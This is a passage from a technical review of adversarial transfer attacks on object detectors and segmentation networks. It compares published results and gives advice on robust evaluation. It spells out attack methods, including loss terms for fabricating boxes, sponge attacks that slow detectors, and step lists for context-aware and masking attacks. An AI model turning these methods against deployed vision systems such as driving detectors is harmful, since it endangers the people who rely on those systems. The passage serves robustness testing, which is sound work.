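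Results labelled "TOG fabrication" can come from two different losses. The group's earlier report, *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), created false objects by increasing the whole loss *L*(*x*′, *O*), which the later paper uses for its untargeted attack. Fabrication reduced the mAP of an SSD detector with 512-pixel input to 8.34 in the earlier report and to 0.50 in the later one.

### Similar scores, different errors

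The table gives mAP under ten-step white-box attacks with perturbations of about 8/255. All rows except the last use the VOC 2007 test set. For mislabelling, Chow and colleagues tried both the most likely and the least likely wrong label for each object, as scored by the detector.

| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most likely wrong label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
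| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 (COCO) | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

All the attacked scores are below 7, so readers cannot tell an attack's goal from its score alone, but they can tell from the number of boxes. On the three detectors for which Chow and colleagues plotted this number, vanishing attacks lowered it, fabrication attacks raised it sharply, and mislabelling attacks left it almost unchanged.

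mAP can even rank attacks in the wrong order. The least likely label gave a lower mAP than the most likely one on all six detectors, which makes it look like the stronger attack. Yet fewer than 80% of objects received the least likely label, and the attack reached its chosen label more often when that label was the most likely wrong one. Nearly all objects ended up with some wrong label. A chosen label is therefore harder to impose than an arbitrary error even when the attacker has the detector's weights.

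### Transfer by goal

Chow and colleagues measured transfer over the whole test set only for untargeted attacks. TOG perturbations made on SSD300 lowered mAP by 51% on SSD512, 40% on the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, 32% on the DarkNet version and 25% on Faster R-CNN. Those made on Faster R-CNN lowered mAP by only 2% on SSD512. Both detectors use VGG-16, so this is a clear exception to the rule that a shared backbone helps transfer. Resizing can't explain the weak transfer, because the same perturbations still lowered Faster R-CNN's own mAP by 78% after being shrunk from 600 to 500 pixels.

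The paper shows results for the separate goals on one photograph of a person on a bicycle, using perturbations crafted on SSD300. Vanishing also worked on SSD512, and fabrication produced many false objects there, though fewer than on SSD300. The perturbation targeting the least likely label made SSD512 report extra objects instead of relabelling the real ones, and the one targeting the most likely label had no effect. Vanishing and fabrication both failed on the DarkNet YOLOv3.

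Winter and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested transfer from TOG's YOLOv3 to MMDetection's YOLOv3 for every TOG variant on a full test set. The last column gives the victim's relative drop divided by the surrogate's.

| Goal | Surrogate mAP (relative drop) | Victim mAP (relative drop) | Share of the drop that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 | – |
| Untargeted | 1.88 (98%) | 59.47 (22%) | 22% |
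| Fabrication | 37.09 (53%) | 68.15 (10%) | 19% |
| Vanishing | 17.22 (78%) | 66.87 (12%) | 15% |
| Most likely wrong label | 20.53 (74%) | 70.24 (7%) | 10% |
| Least likely label | 16.44 (79%) | 69.68 (8%) | 10% |

Untargeted perturbations did about three times as much damage to the victim as mislabelling ones. This ranking of goals is plausible, but the evidence covers only one pair of detectors with the same architecture. The white-box scores for the separate goals are much higher than those of Chow and colleagues, so these perturbations had probably lost strength before the transfer test. The table reports mAP, which can't show whether the vanishing perturbations made objects vanish on the victim or did some other damage.

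### Vanishing and fabrication on detection transformers

Yahn and colleagues built two versions of AFOG, their white-box attack. The vanishing version uses an empty list as the desired output, as TOG does. The fabrication version removes the usual confidence threshold of 0.5, treats every box the detector proposes as a real object with a score of 1, and pushes the detector towards that output. The table shows COCO mAP for six of their twelve detectors, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten steps.

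| Detector | Clean | AFOG, untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Vanishing attacks left a lower mAP than fabrication attacks on eleven of the twelve detectors, with AlignDETR the exception. A detector could report dozens of false objects and lose little mAP as long as it ranked the real ones higher, so this result doesn't show that detection transformers resist fabrication. How robust a detector appears can also depend on the attack's goal. AlignDETR and DETA did best under untargeted AFOG but lost almost all their mAP to both fabrication and vanishing.

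### False boxes and non-maximum suppression

YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes for a 416-by-416-pixel image. A confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS) normally remove nearly all of them. An attack can therefore fabricate thousands of objects by getting existing candidates past these two filters.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, do this with a loss that adds up two terms for each candidate of the chosen classes:

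(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)².

Lowering the first term moves a box's confidence past the threshold, and lowering the second shrinks the box until it no longer overlaps its neighbours. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels whose centres are 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one. If both shrink to 10 by 10 pixels around the same centres, their IoU is 0 and both survive.

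At least 90% of the boxes YOLOv3 output under attack were false, and up to 99.9% were at the strongest settings. The tests used only 10 to 100 COCO images, perhaps because each took about 22 minutes to attack. Soft-NMS, which lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, did not stop the attack. Wang and colleagues expected poor transfer between backbones because the feature maps differ so much, so they optimized one perturbation on YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together. It worked on all three, but since it was optimized on them, the result doesn't show transfer to an unseen detector.

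*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) uses false candidates to slow a detector down. NMS compares boxes with each other, so its running time grows with the number of candidates. The attack's loss raises low confidences to the threshold of 0.25 and shrinks the boxes, and an optional third term preserves the detection of real objects. On driving images, the strongest setting increased the candidates that reached NMS in YOLOv5s from 80 to 19,200, and the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A gentler setting produced 9,000 candidates and preserved 77% of the objects. In a video test with the strongest setting, the detector slowed from about 40 frames a second to 16.

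Shapira and colleagues tested the strong YOLOv5s perturbation, which was designed to add objects, on other YOLO versions. Only 10 candidates reached NMS in YOLOv3 and 5 in YOLOv4. The researchers describe this as a failure to transfer, since neither detector slowed down. But the perturbation made most objects vanish, with YOLOv3 finding only 10% of its original objects and YOLOv4 only 5%. Some of this loss may come from the perturbation's strength alone, because random patterns with the same limit also reduced NMS time on YOLOv5s.

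A perturbation made on two YOLO versions gave the same result. It produced more than 10,000 candidates each on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s but only 10 on YOLOv3, which found 12% of its objects. The table's caption names YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 as the surrogates, but the numbers fit YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s much better. If those two were the surrogates, fabrication worked only on the networks used to make the perturbation.

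Winter and colleagues also used the strong setting, but most real objects were still detected. Even on YOLOv3, the surrogate, the share of objects found and correctly labelled (CSR) fell by only 11.4%. They attribute this to the attack's aim of preserving real detections, but the term for that aim has zero weight at this setting. A lower confidence threshold in their scoring, or damage to the perturbation from resizing, would explain the result better.

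These attacks have less to exploit in detectors without NMS, such as DETR and some recent YOLO versions, because shrinking the boxes helps only if a later step deletes overlapping ones. DETR also limits the number of false objects, since each of its 100 object queries yields at most one box. An attack can still fabricate objects by changing a query's prediction from "no object" to an object. AFOG's fabrication version severely degrades both AlignDETR, which has no NMS, and DETA, a detection transformer that reintroduced NMS.

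### Why a chosen label transfers poorly

An untargeted attack on an object's class in a COCO detector succeeds with any of 79 wrong labels, but an attack with a chosen label succeeds with only one. For example, a surrogate might give an object a score of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "bus". A perturbation that takes 3 from "dog" and adds 3 to "bus" leaves scores of 2, 3 and 4, so the label becomes "bus". If the victim starts with the same scores but its features respond less, the perturbation might take 2.5 from "dog" and add only 1 to "bus". The scores are then 2.5, 3 and 2, so the label becomes "cat", which is wrong but isn't the label the attacker chose. The victim must also still detect the object, because otherwise there is no label to change.

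The rest of the scene may also make the chosen label harder to produce. Detectors use an object's surroundings to recognize it, and a boat is unlikely to appear beside a stop sign. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, therefore change other objects to fit the new label. To make a detector label a bird as a table, their attack, which Winter and colleagues call CAA, might also make it label a second bird as a chair and detect another chair nearby. The attack picks these other objects using statistics on which classes appear together in training images, at what distances and in what sizes.

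The table gives the percentage of images, out of 500 from each dataset, in which the chosen object received the chosen label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. The nominal budget is 10/255, but the actual changes may have been several times as large, because CAA's limit applies to each step.

| Detector | VOC: no helpers | VOC: random helpers | VOC: fitting helpers | COCO: no helpers | COCO: random helpers | COCO: fitting helpers |
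|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 40.0 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 53.8 | 69.2 | 75.6 | 32.2 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| RetinaNet | 13.8 | 19.4 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Libra R-CNN | 9.2 | 17.4 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| FoveaBox | 22.2 | 31.6 | 33.6 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| FreeAnchor | 27.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| DETR | 9.6 | 17.4 | 20.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
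| Deformable DETR | 23.2 | 36.8 | 39.2 | 19.0 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

On VOC, the average success rate on the six victims rises from 17.6% without helpers to 29.2% with helpers that fit the scene. Random helpers already give 26.7%, so the scene statistics account for only about a fifth of the gain, compared with about half on COCO. Much of the rest probably comes from extra attempts. The attack first tries without helpers, sends the result to the victim, and adds a helper only if the label hasn't changed, for two to six model queries in all. Because it can stop at its first success, it will succeed more often than a single attempt even if the helpers have no effect.

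At a nominal budget of 30/255, the rates with fitting helpers rose to between 40.2% and 63.6% on VOC and between 21.2% and 48.6% on COCO. DETR had the lowest rate on both datasets, but Deformable DETR was among the easiest detectors to attack, so detection transformers were not consistently harder or easier targets in these tests.

Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, remove the extra attempts. Their attack works as follows:

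1. List the objects in the image and choose one object's new label.
2. Find new labels for the other objects such that every pair of labels in the resulting list has appeared together in training images. If a crosswalk becomes a boat, a stop sign might become water.
3. Look up how often the attack turns each original class into each new one on a surrogate, and choose the plan most likely to succeed.
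4. Compute the perturbation and send it once.

The victim in this test also checks whether its detected objects fit together, and an attack fails if the check raises an alarm. On VOC, the single attempt succeeded about as often as a five-query attack in the white-box setting and a three-query attack in the black-box setting. It also did much better than attacks that ignore context, but this is weak evidence about ordinary detectors, because the check is designed to catch those attacks. The results do show that checking for odd combinations of objects is a weak defence against an attacker who knows the statistics the check uses.

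### What a classifier surrogate can aim for

A classifier has no objectness score and no boxes, so an attacker who has only a classifier can't compute TOG's losses for vanishing or fabrication. An ImageNet classifier also has no label for "nothing here". The attacker can try to cause any wrong label, cause one chosen label, or disturb the classifier's features. A chosen label applies to the whole image unless the attacker crops out a single object, and it must be one of ImageNet's thousand labels, which don't include "pedestrian".

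Perturbations made on classifiers should therefore cause mostly untargeted damage to a detector. Lu et al. and Naseer et al. measured detector performance by mAP, which doesn't show how many objects the detectors missed, invented or relabelled, so the large drops they reported could come from any mixture of these errors.

The closest available breakdown is for OSFD, which also disturbs features but uses detectors as surrogates. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD perturbations from Mask R-CNN reduced DETR's CSR from 91.9% to about 31% and its AP_loc, which ignores labels, from 83.0 to about 6.6. If DETR still found 31% of the objects, its average precision over those objects was at most about 21%. It must therefore have reported several false or misplaced boxes for each correct one, often with higher confidence, and missed or mislabelled more than two thirds of the objects. Feature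 attacks on classifiers may cause a similar mixture, but testing this requires counts of each type of error.

### Matching the count to the goal

The success rates that Chow and colleagues define for TOG are a good starting point, but the fabrication rate needs changing. It is the share of images in which the detector reports more boxes after the attack than before. One extra box therefore counts as much as a thousand, and an attack that removes five real objects and adds five false ones counts as a failure because the number of boxes stays the same.

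It is better to count errors per object, at the real system's confidence threshold and a fixed IoU such as 0.5. A tester should report every count for the clean images, the attacked images and the noise control, whatever the attack's goal.

| Goal | Count to report |
|---|---|
| Vanishing | objects found in the clean image that have no overlapping box of any class under attack, as a share of all objects found in the clean image |
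| Fabrication | boxes per image that overlap no real object |
| Mislabelling, any wrong label | correctly labelled objects whose most confident overlapping box gets a wrong label under attack |
| Mislabelling, chosen label | those of the relabelled objects that get the requested label |
| Slowing the detector | candidates that reach NMS, and processing time per image |
| Untargeted | missed objects, false boxes and relabelled objects, each counted separately |

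## Testing semantic segmentation networks

Segmentation networks are reputed to resist perturbations made on other segmentation networks, largely because of a 2017 test in which Xie and colleagues computed DAG perturbations on four fully convolutional networks (FCNs) and also tried them on two DeepLab networks. DeepLab is a later design with dilated convolutions, which sample pixels spaced apart so that each output draws on a larger area. The table gives mIoU on 736 VOC images. A plus sign marks the FCNs trained on about 10% more images.

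| Perturbation from | FCN, AlexNet | FCN, AlexNet+ | FCN, VGG-16 | FCN, VGG-16+ | DeepLab, VGG-16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.04 | 48.92 | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| FCN, AlexNet | 3.98 | 7.94 | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| FCN, AlexNet+ | 5.10 | 3.98 | 64.60 | 66.36 | 69.98 | 75.52 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 46.21 | 47.38 | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| FCN, VGG-16+ | 46.10 | 47.21 | 12.72 | 4.18 | 46.33 | 73.76 |

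Perturbations from the VGG-16 FCN removed 76% of the score of the same network trained on more images. They removed 36% of DeepLab's score when it used a VGG-16 backbone and 3% when it used a ResNet-101 backbone.

DAG's perturbations were tiny, as they were on detectors, so the last figure does not necessarily show strong resistance. On the VGG-16 FCN, the perturbations had a root-mean-square (RMS) size of about 0.4 out of 255.

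### How much the size of the change explains

In *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a range of attacks on a VGG-16 FCN with a budget of 8/255. All took ten steps except the single-step attack. The paper reports image quality after each attack as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts to an approximate RMS change of 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20). The last two columns show relative drops in mIoU on VOC.

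| Attack on the VGG-16 FCN | RMS change (out of 255) | DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 1.9 | 37% | 29% |
| SegPGD | 3.3 | 56% | 44% |
| PGD with random resizing | 3.4 | 77% | 67% |
| PGD | 3.7 | 74% | 62% |
| PGD with Nesterov momentum | 5.9 | 79% | 71% |
| Single step | 7.9 | 49% | 40% |

Every attack had the same budget, but the actual perturbations differed fourfold in size. DAG's perturbations were over four times as large here as in the 2017 test, and they lowered a ResNet-101 DeepLab's score by 29% instead of 3%. The two DeepLab versions aren't identical, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

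Larger perturbations did not always do more damage. The single-step attack made the largest changes but did less damage than PGD, while random resizing did more damage than plain PGD with slightly smaller changes. Momentum also did more damage than PGD, but this is harder to interpret because its changes were much larger. The comparison is clearer for a DeepLabv3 surrogate with a ResNet-50, where adding random resizing and gradient blurring to momentum raised the drop on the ResNet-101 network from 67% to 74% without changing the perturbation size.

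Transfer was also much stronger in one direction. PGD perturbations made on the FCN cut the ResNet-50 DeepLabv3's score by 74%, while those made on the DeepLabv3 cut the FCN's by only 13%. The FCN's perturbations were about 40% larger, which explains part of the difference. VGG-16 was also an unusually good surrogate in the classifier tests of Lu and colleagues.

### Same backbone, different head

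*TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu and colleagues, 2023) separates the backbone from the head in its tests. It uses PSPNet, which combines information from different scales by pooling features over regions of several sizes, and DeepLabv3, which does so by applying dilated convolutions with several spacings. The table gives mIoU on VOC under PGD.

| PGD perturbation from | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 |
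|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.55 | 79.11 | 78.17 | 80.55 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 4.60 | 36.91 | 5.05 | 38.59 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 31.67 | 2.88 | 31.18 | 5.42 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 4.04 | 32.49 | 3.72 | 33.81 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 31.23 | 4.84 | 30.67 | 3.48 |

When surrogate and victim had the same backbone but different heads, the victim lost 93% to 95% of its score, almost as much as in a white-box attack. When their ResNet depths differed, the victim lost 52% to 61%. Sharing a head made no visible difference. Perturbations from the ResNet-50 PSPNet lowered the score of the ResNet-101 PSPNet by 53% and that of the ResNet-101 DeepLabv3 by 52%. Explanations that attribute poor transfer to differences between heads must account for these results.

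### Overfitting to the surrogate

In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured the victims' scores as the number of attack steps grew. They limited perturbations to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under 8/255. When they attacked classifiers, transfer to other classifiers improved at first but worsened with many steps, such as 100. Transfer to other segmentation networks started to decline after about five steps when the surrogate was a ResNet-50 PSPNet, but did not decline in 10,000 steps when it was a VGG-16 FCN.

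Gu and colleagues blame the skip connections in ResNets, which add a block's input to its output. They say that later attack steps increasingly exploit what the surrogate has learned in the bypassed layers, which differs from what other networks learn there. They also suspect that averaging the gradient over all pixels makes the perturbation fit the surrogate faster. Averaging can't be enough on its own, since the attack on the FCN does it too.

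Overfitting is therefore a problem for ResNet surrogates, and the common choice of ten steps may be too many. Overfitting doesn't explain the limits of VGG-16 surrogates, however. After 1,000 steps, perturbations from the FCN still left a ResNet-101 DeepLabv3 with 51% of its clean score.

### Pixels that are already wrong

An attack on a segmentation network usually sums the cross-entropy loss over all pixels. If the network gives a pixel's true class the probability *p*, the gradient of that pixel's loss with respect to the class's raw score has size 1 − *p*. This is 0.01 for a correctly labeled pixel with *p* = 0.99 and 0.99 for a mislabeled pixel with *p* = 0.01. The mislabeled pixel therefore has 99 times as much influence on the perturbation, even though the attack has already succeeded on it.

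SegPGD corrects this imbalance by weighting the two groups:

*L* = (1 − λ) · (loss of correct pixels) + λ · (loss of wrong pixels),

where λ changes over the course of the attack. If the imbalance were a main cause of poor transfer, SegPGD should transfer much better than PGD. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, it lowered the ResNet-50 PSPNet it was computed on from 4.60 to 2.09 mIoU, but the ResNet-101 PSPNet only from 36.91 to 36.76.

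He and colleagues found that SegPGD transferred less well than PGD in all twelve pairs of different networks. But their SegPGD was also weaker than PGD on every surrogate, whereas the method is designed to be stronger and Jia and colleagues found that it was. Poor settings may explain the discrepancy.

TranSegPGD adds a second rule that gives more weight to pixels whose predicted class probabilities have moved furthest from those on the clean image. It lowered the victim models' mIoU by 1.3 to 3.3 points more than PGD did when perturbations were transferred between ResNets of different depths. Reweighting the output loss makes white-box attacks more efficient but has improved transfer only slightly.

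### Dependence on context

Segmentation networks use an object's surroundings to label it, so a network might use nearby parts of the image to correct the damage to one object. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) suggested that the low transfer they saw may be due to different networks using those surroundings differently. Their tests included three networks of the same architecture trained from different initial weights. But the attacks aimed for a chosen labelling, which is much harder to transfer than an arbitrary error.

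Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, built an attack on the idea that context protects the victim. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into 16 cells.
2. Keep a random rectangle in each cell, with sides of 32 pixels in the default setting, and black out everything else.
3. Make five such masked copies.
4. Compute the pixel loss on the copies and change the perturbation to raise it.
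5. Repeat this for ten iterations with new rectangles.

In a 512 by 512 pixel image, the 16 squares cover about 6% of the area, so the perturbation has to work on fragments with hardly any context. The content of the fragments matters. When Song and colleagues optimized on an all-black image instead, the victim lost only 2.76 mIoU points, about as much as under random noise (2.53).

The next table shows relative drops on VOC at 8/255. The surrogate was an FCN, with a ResNet-50 backbone in the third column and a MobileNet backbone in the last.

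| Attack | RMS change (out of 255) | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.3 | 50% | 33% |
| EBAD | 3.3 | 66% | 54% |
| PGD with momentum | 6.2 | 68% | 52% |
| SegTrans | 7.5 | 83% | 60% |

Song and colleagues report that SegTrans has an average gain of 8.55% over EBAD, meaning 8.55 mIoU points. SegTrans's perturbations were more than twice as large as EBAD's, so this comparison favors SegTrans. The comparison with Momentum is fairer because SegTrans's perturbations were only about a fifth larger. SegTrans still outperformed Momentum by an average of 9.8 points across the twelve published comparisons, so the masking probably helps.

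It is unclear whether context makes segmentation networks harder to attack with transferred perturbations. Song and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often after they removed the background around the objects. That fits their explanation, but an object on a black background is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's predictions may have been less confident to begin with. The results for PSPNet and DeepLabv3 are also evidence against context being a major barrier. Their heads gather context in different ways, yet perturbations transferred between them with almost no loss of effect when the backbone was the same.

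Backbones also affected SegTrans's results. Perturbations from the ResNet-50 FCN removed 98% of a PSPNet's score when the PSPNet used a ResNet-50 backbone, 82% when it used a ResNet-101 and 75% when it used a MobileNet. The paper's main success rate of over 50% covers 288 pairs of networks, including each network paired with itself. In the weakest pair, the target network lost only 25 points.

### Image scale

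DeepLab v2 processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights, which makes it well suited to testing the effect of scale. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked each of these branches separately and all three together. The table gives the relative drop in IoU on VOC under a ten-step targeted attack at 8/255. The DeepLab rows use a ResNet-101.

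| Victim | Made at 50% | Made at 75% | Made at 100% | Made at all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab v2 at 50% | 82.0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepLab v2 at 75% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 10.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepLab v2 at 100% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| DeepLab v2 at all three | 0.4% | 9.8% | 8.1% | 78.5% |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 1.6% | 14.8% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | 0.6% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 25.9% |

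A perturbation that removed 84.5% of the score at full size removed 3.1% at half size, with the same weights. Shrinking can erase a fine pattern, which explains this result but not the reverse one. The full-size branch received the half-size perturbation unshrunk, and its score did not fall. The filters apparently respond to different patterns at each scale.

Attacking all three scales together solved this problem within DeepLab but not between networks, where the drop on the VGG-16 FCN rose only from 15.1% to 21.5%. These figures understate how well perturbations can transfer because the attack was targeted. An untargeted single step at full size caused a 34% drop on the same FCN, and using all three scales added less than half a point to that.

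Gu and colleagues had more success by varying the scale continuously. At every step, their attack resizes the image and its true mask by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The next table gives relative drops on VOC with the VGG-16 FCN as the surrogate. Both columns use 1,000 attack steps.

| Victim | Fixed scale | Random scale |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 62% | 84% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 49% | 74% |
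| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 59% | 88% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 49% | 71% |

They conclude that the multi-scale design of segmentation networks limits transfer. It is equally plausible that random scaling works as input diversity does on classifiers, by keeping the attack from relying on details specific to the surrogate. With random scaling, even perturbations from ResNet surrogates kept improving for thousands of steps. Perturbations also transfer easily between PSPNet and DeepLabv3 when the two share a backbone, which suggests that differences in how heads handle scale matter less than the scale of the input.

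Later comparisons can make random scaling look weak. Song and colleagues tested it with the same attack settings as the other methods, with a default of ten iterations, whereas Gu and colleagues needed about 200 for good transfer. They also tested adversarially trained victim models, which were much more robust. Random-scaling perturbations crafted on the FCN reduced the mIoU of a ResNet-50 PSPNet from 73.46 to 66.89, a relative drop of 9%.

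### GenSeg and Mask2Former

*GenSeg* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator that perturbs an image in a single pass, within a budget of 8/255. During training, a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 extracts features from the clean and perturbed images, and the generator learns from two losses. The first pushes the two sets of features apart, giving the most weight to locations where they are still similar. The second uses the ground-truth masks to compute an average feature for each class, then pushes every feature away from its own class's average and pulls the averages of different classes together.

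In a test on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, a PSPNet lost 43.5 mIoU points when the attack weighted all features equally and 55.4 when it put extra weight on unchanged features. Focusing an attack on what it hasn't yet damaged may therefore help after all, if it measures damage in the features and not in the labels.

The attacked networks included Mask2Former, which uses attention and a set of learned queries to predict masks, much as DETR predicts boxes. All networks and the generator were trained on VOC. The table gives relative drops in mIoU.

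| Victim | Clean mIoU | GenSeg | SegPGD from PSPNet, ResNet-50 | SegPGD from Mask2Former, Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 70% | 89% (white-box) | 35% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 78.4 | 61% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 70% | 35% | 37% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 78.7 | 66% | 21% | 33% |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-101 | 80.4 | 57% | 25% | 34% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 82.1 | 68% | 16% | 44% |
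| Mask2Former, Swin-S | 82.5 | 61% | 14% | 91% (white-box) |

GenSeg removed 61% to 68% of the scores of the Swin versions of Mask2Former, and SegPGD removed 91% when it had the weights, yet a tester with only the fourth column would rate these models as fairly safe. In the BDD100k matrix, perturbations from a ResNet-50 RetinaNet at 16/255 also removed 65% of Mask2Former's score. None of these studies includes SegFormer, another widely used transformer, so they don't show how well it resists transfer.

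GenSeg's lead over the older attacks may be smaller than it appears in the table. SegPGD from a ResNet-50 PSPNet removed 35% from a ResNet-50 DeepLabv3 in this test but 97% in Jia and colleagues' test. Gu and colleagues also used five steps of similar size for that pair and removed 92%, so the small number of steps doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the two networks in the GenSeg test started from different pretrained weights, but Zhang and colleagues do not examine this.

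The attack's strength also depends on the images used to train the generator. On VOC images, the ResNet-50 PSPNet lost 70% with a generator trained on VOC, 45% with one trained on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, and 28.5% with one trained on Cityscapes. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of scenes the victim network handles should expect results closer to the two lower figures.

### Weak transfer in change detection

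*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) found far less transfer than any of these. It attacked networks that take two satellite images of the same place at different times and output the type of land cover before and after each change. It computed PGD perturbations for both images. The table gives the relative drop in the networks' main score, an F-score for correctly labelled changes, averaged over four datasets.

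| Perturbation from (encoder) | HRSCD4 | EGMSNet | BGSNet | CPGNet | ChangeMamba | FoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 (U-Net type) | 85.36% | 0.62% | 0.53% | 0.80% | 0.73% | 0.59% |
| EGMSNet (ResNet-34) | 1.05% | 89.62% | 2.72% | 3.47% | 3.64% | 3.35% |
| BGSNet (PVTv2-B2) | 0.59% | 1.94% | 89.20% | 12.76% | 3.55% | 3.05% |
| CPGNet (PVTv2-B2) | 0.87% | 3.42% | 26.59% | 89.59% | 7.29% | 6.18% |
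| ChangeMamba (VSSM-Base) | 0.76% | 2.92% | 4.72% | 5.82% | 89.69% | 10.34% |
| FoBa (VSSM-Small) | 0.84% | 2.76% | 4.50% | 5.07% | 11.54% | 85.20% |

The perturbations reduced the performance of the network they were made on by 88.11% on average, and that of the other networks by 4.43%. BGSNet and CPGNet have the same transformer encoder, and ChangeMamba and FoBa have two sizes of the same state-space encoder, a newer alternative to attention. The average reduction was 15.3% within these two pairs and 2.8% for the remaining combinations. Many of those smaller reductions hardly count as transfer, because shifting the images by up to one pixel already reduced performance by 1.4% to 3.2%.

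The attack used a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and no momentum, random resizing or feature loss. Yu and colleagues warn that the low average doesn't show the networks are secure, since they didn't try attacks designed to transfer. The related encoders still stand out, so the matrix is better evidence about backbones than about how safe these networks are.

### Why classifier perturbations can still do heavy damage

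Lu and colleagues cut DeepLabv3's score by at least two thirds using dispersion reduction on a VGG-16 classifier. Larger perturbations may explain why a classifier succeeded where segmentation networks failed. Their budget was 16/255, eight times that of Yu and colleagues, and 100 large steps can bring the change in most colour values close to that limit. The DAG perturbations in the 2017 test had an RMS size of 0.4.

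The attacks also used different losses. Dispersion reduction disturbs a middle layer, whereas DAG and the change-detection attack target the surrogate's output. GenSeg also attacks features, and it removed 66% from the score of a ResNet-101 DeepLabv3 with half the perturbation budget that Lu and colleagues used. Its pretrained ResNet-50 was probably an ImageNet classifier. If so, GenSeg is also a classifier attack, helped by segmentation masks during training.

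A matching backbone can't explain the damage in Lu and colleagues' tests, since VGG-16 has little in common with the victim's ResNet-101. But segmentation networks with the same mismatch were also good surrogates once the perturbations were large enough. At 8/255, perturbations from the VGG-16 FCN removed 62% from a ResNet-101 DeepLabv3+ with plain PGD and 71% with momentum. So the contradiction mostly disappears when the perturbation budgets are comparable. None of these studies compared a classifier and a segmentation network with the same backbone as surrogates under the same feature loss and RMS change.

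### What to vary in a segmentation test

A failed transfer is informative only if the attack had a fair chance, so a test should vary at least:

- **The backbone.** Choose surrogates by backbone, as for a detector, and include a VGG-16 FCN, which transferred well even to ResNet victims.
- **The number of steps.** Try 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 for each surrogate, because a ResNet can overfit at a point where a VGG-16 is still improving.
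- **The scale.** Run the attack with and without random resizing of the image and mask, and score the victim at each input size it might use.
- **The loss.** Compare the usual pixel loss with a feature loss on the same surrogate.
- **The size of the change.** Test 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and report the RMS change next to each budget. Scaling the perturbations to the same RMS size shows whether one attack is better or just larger.

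### Reporting the loss for each class

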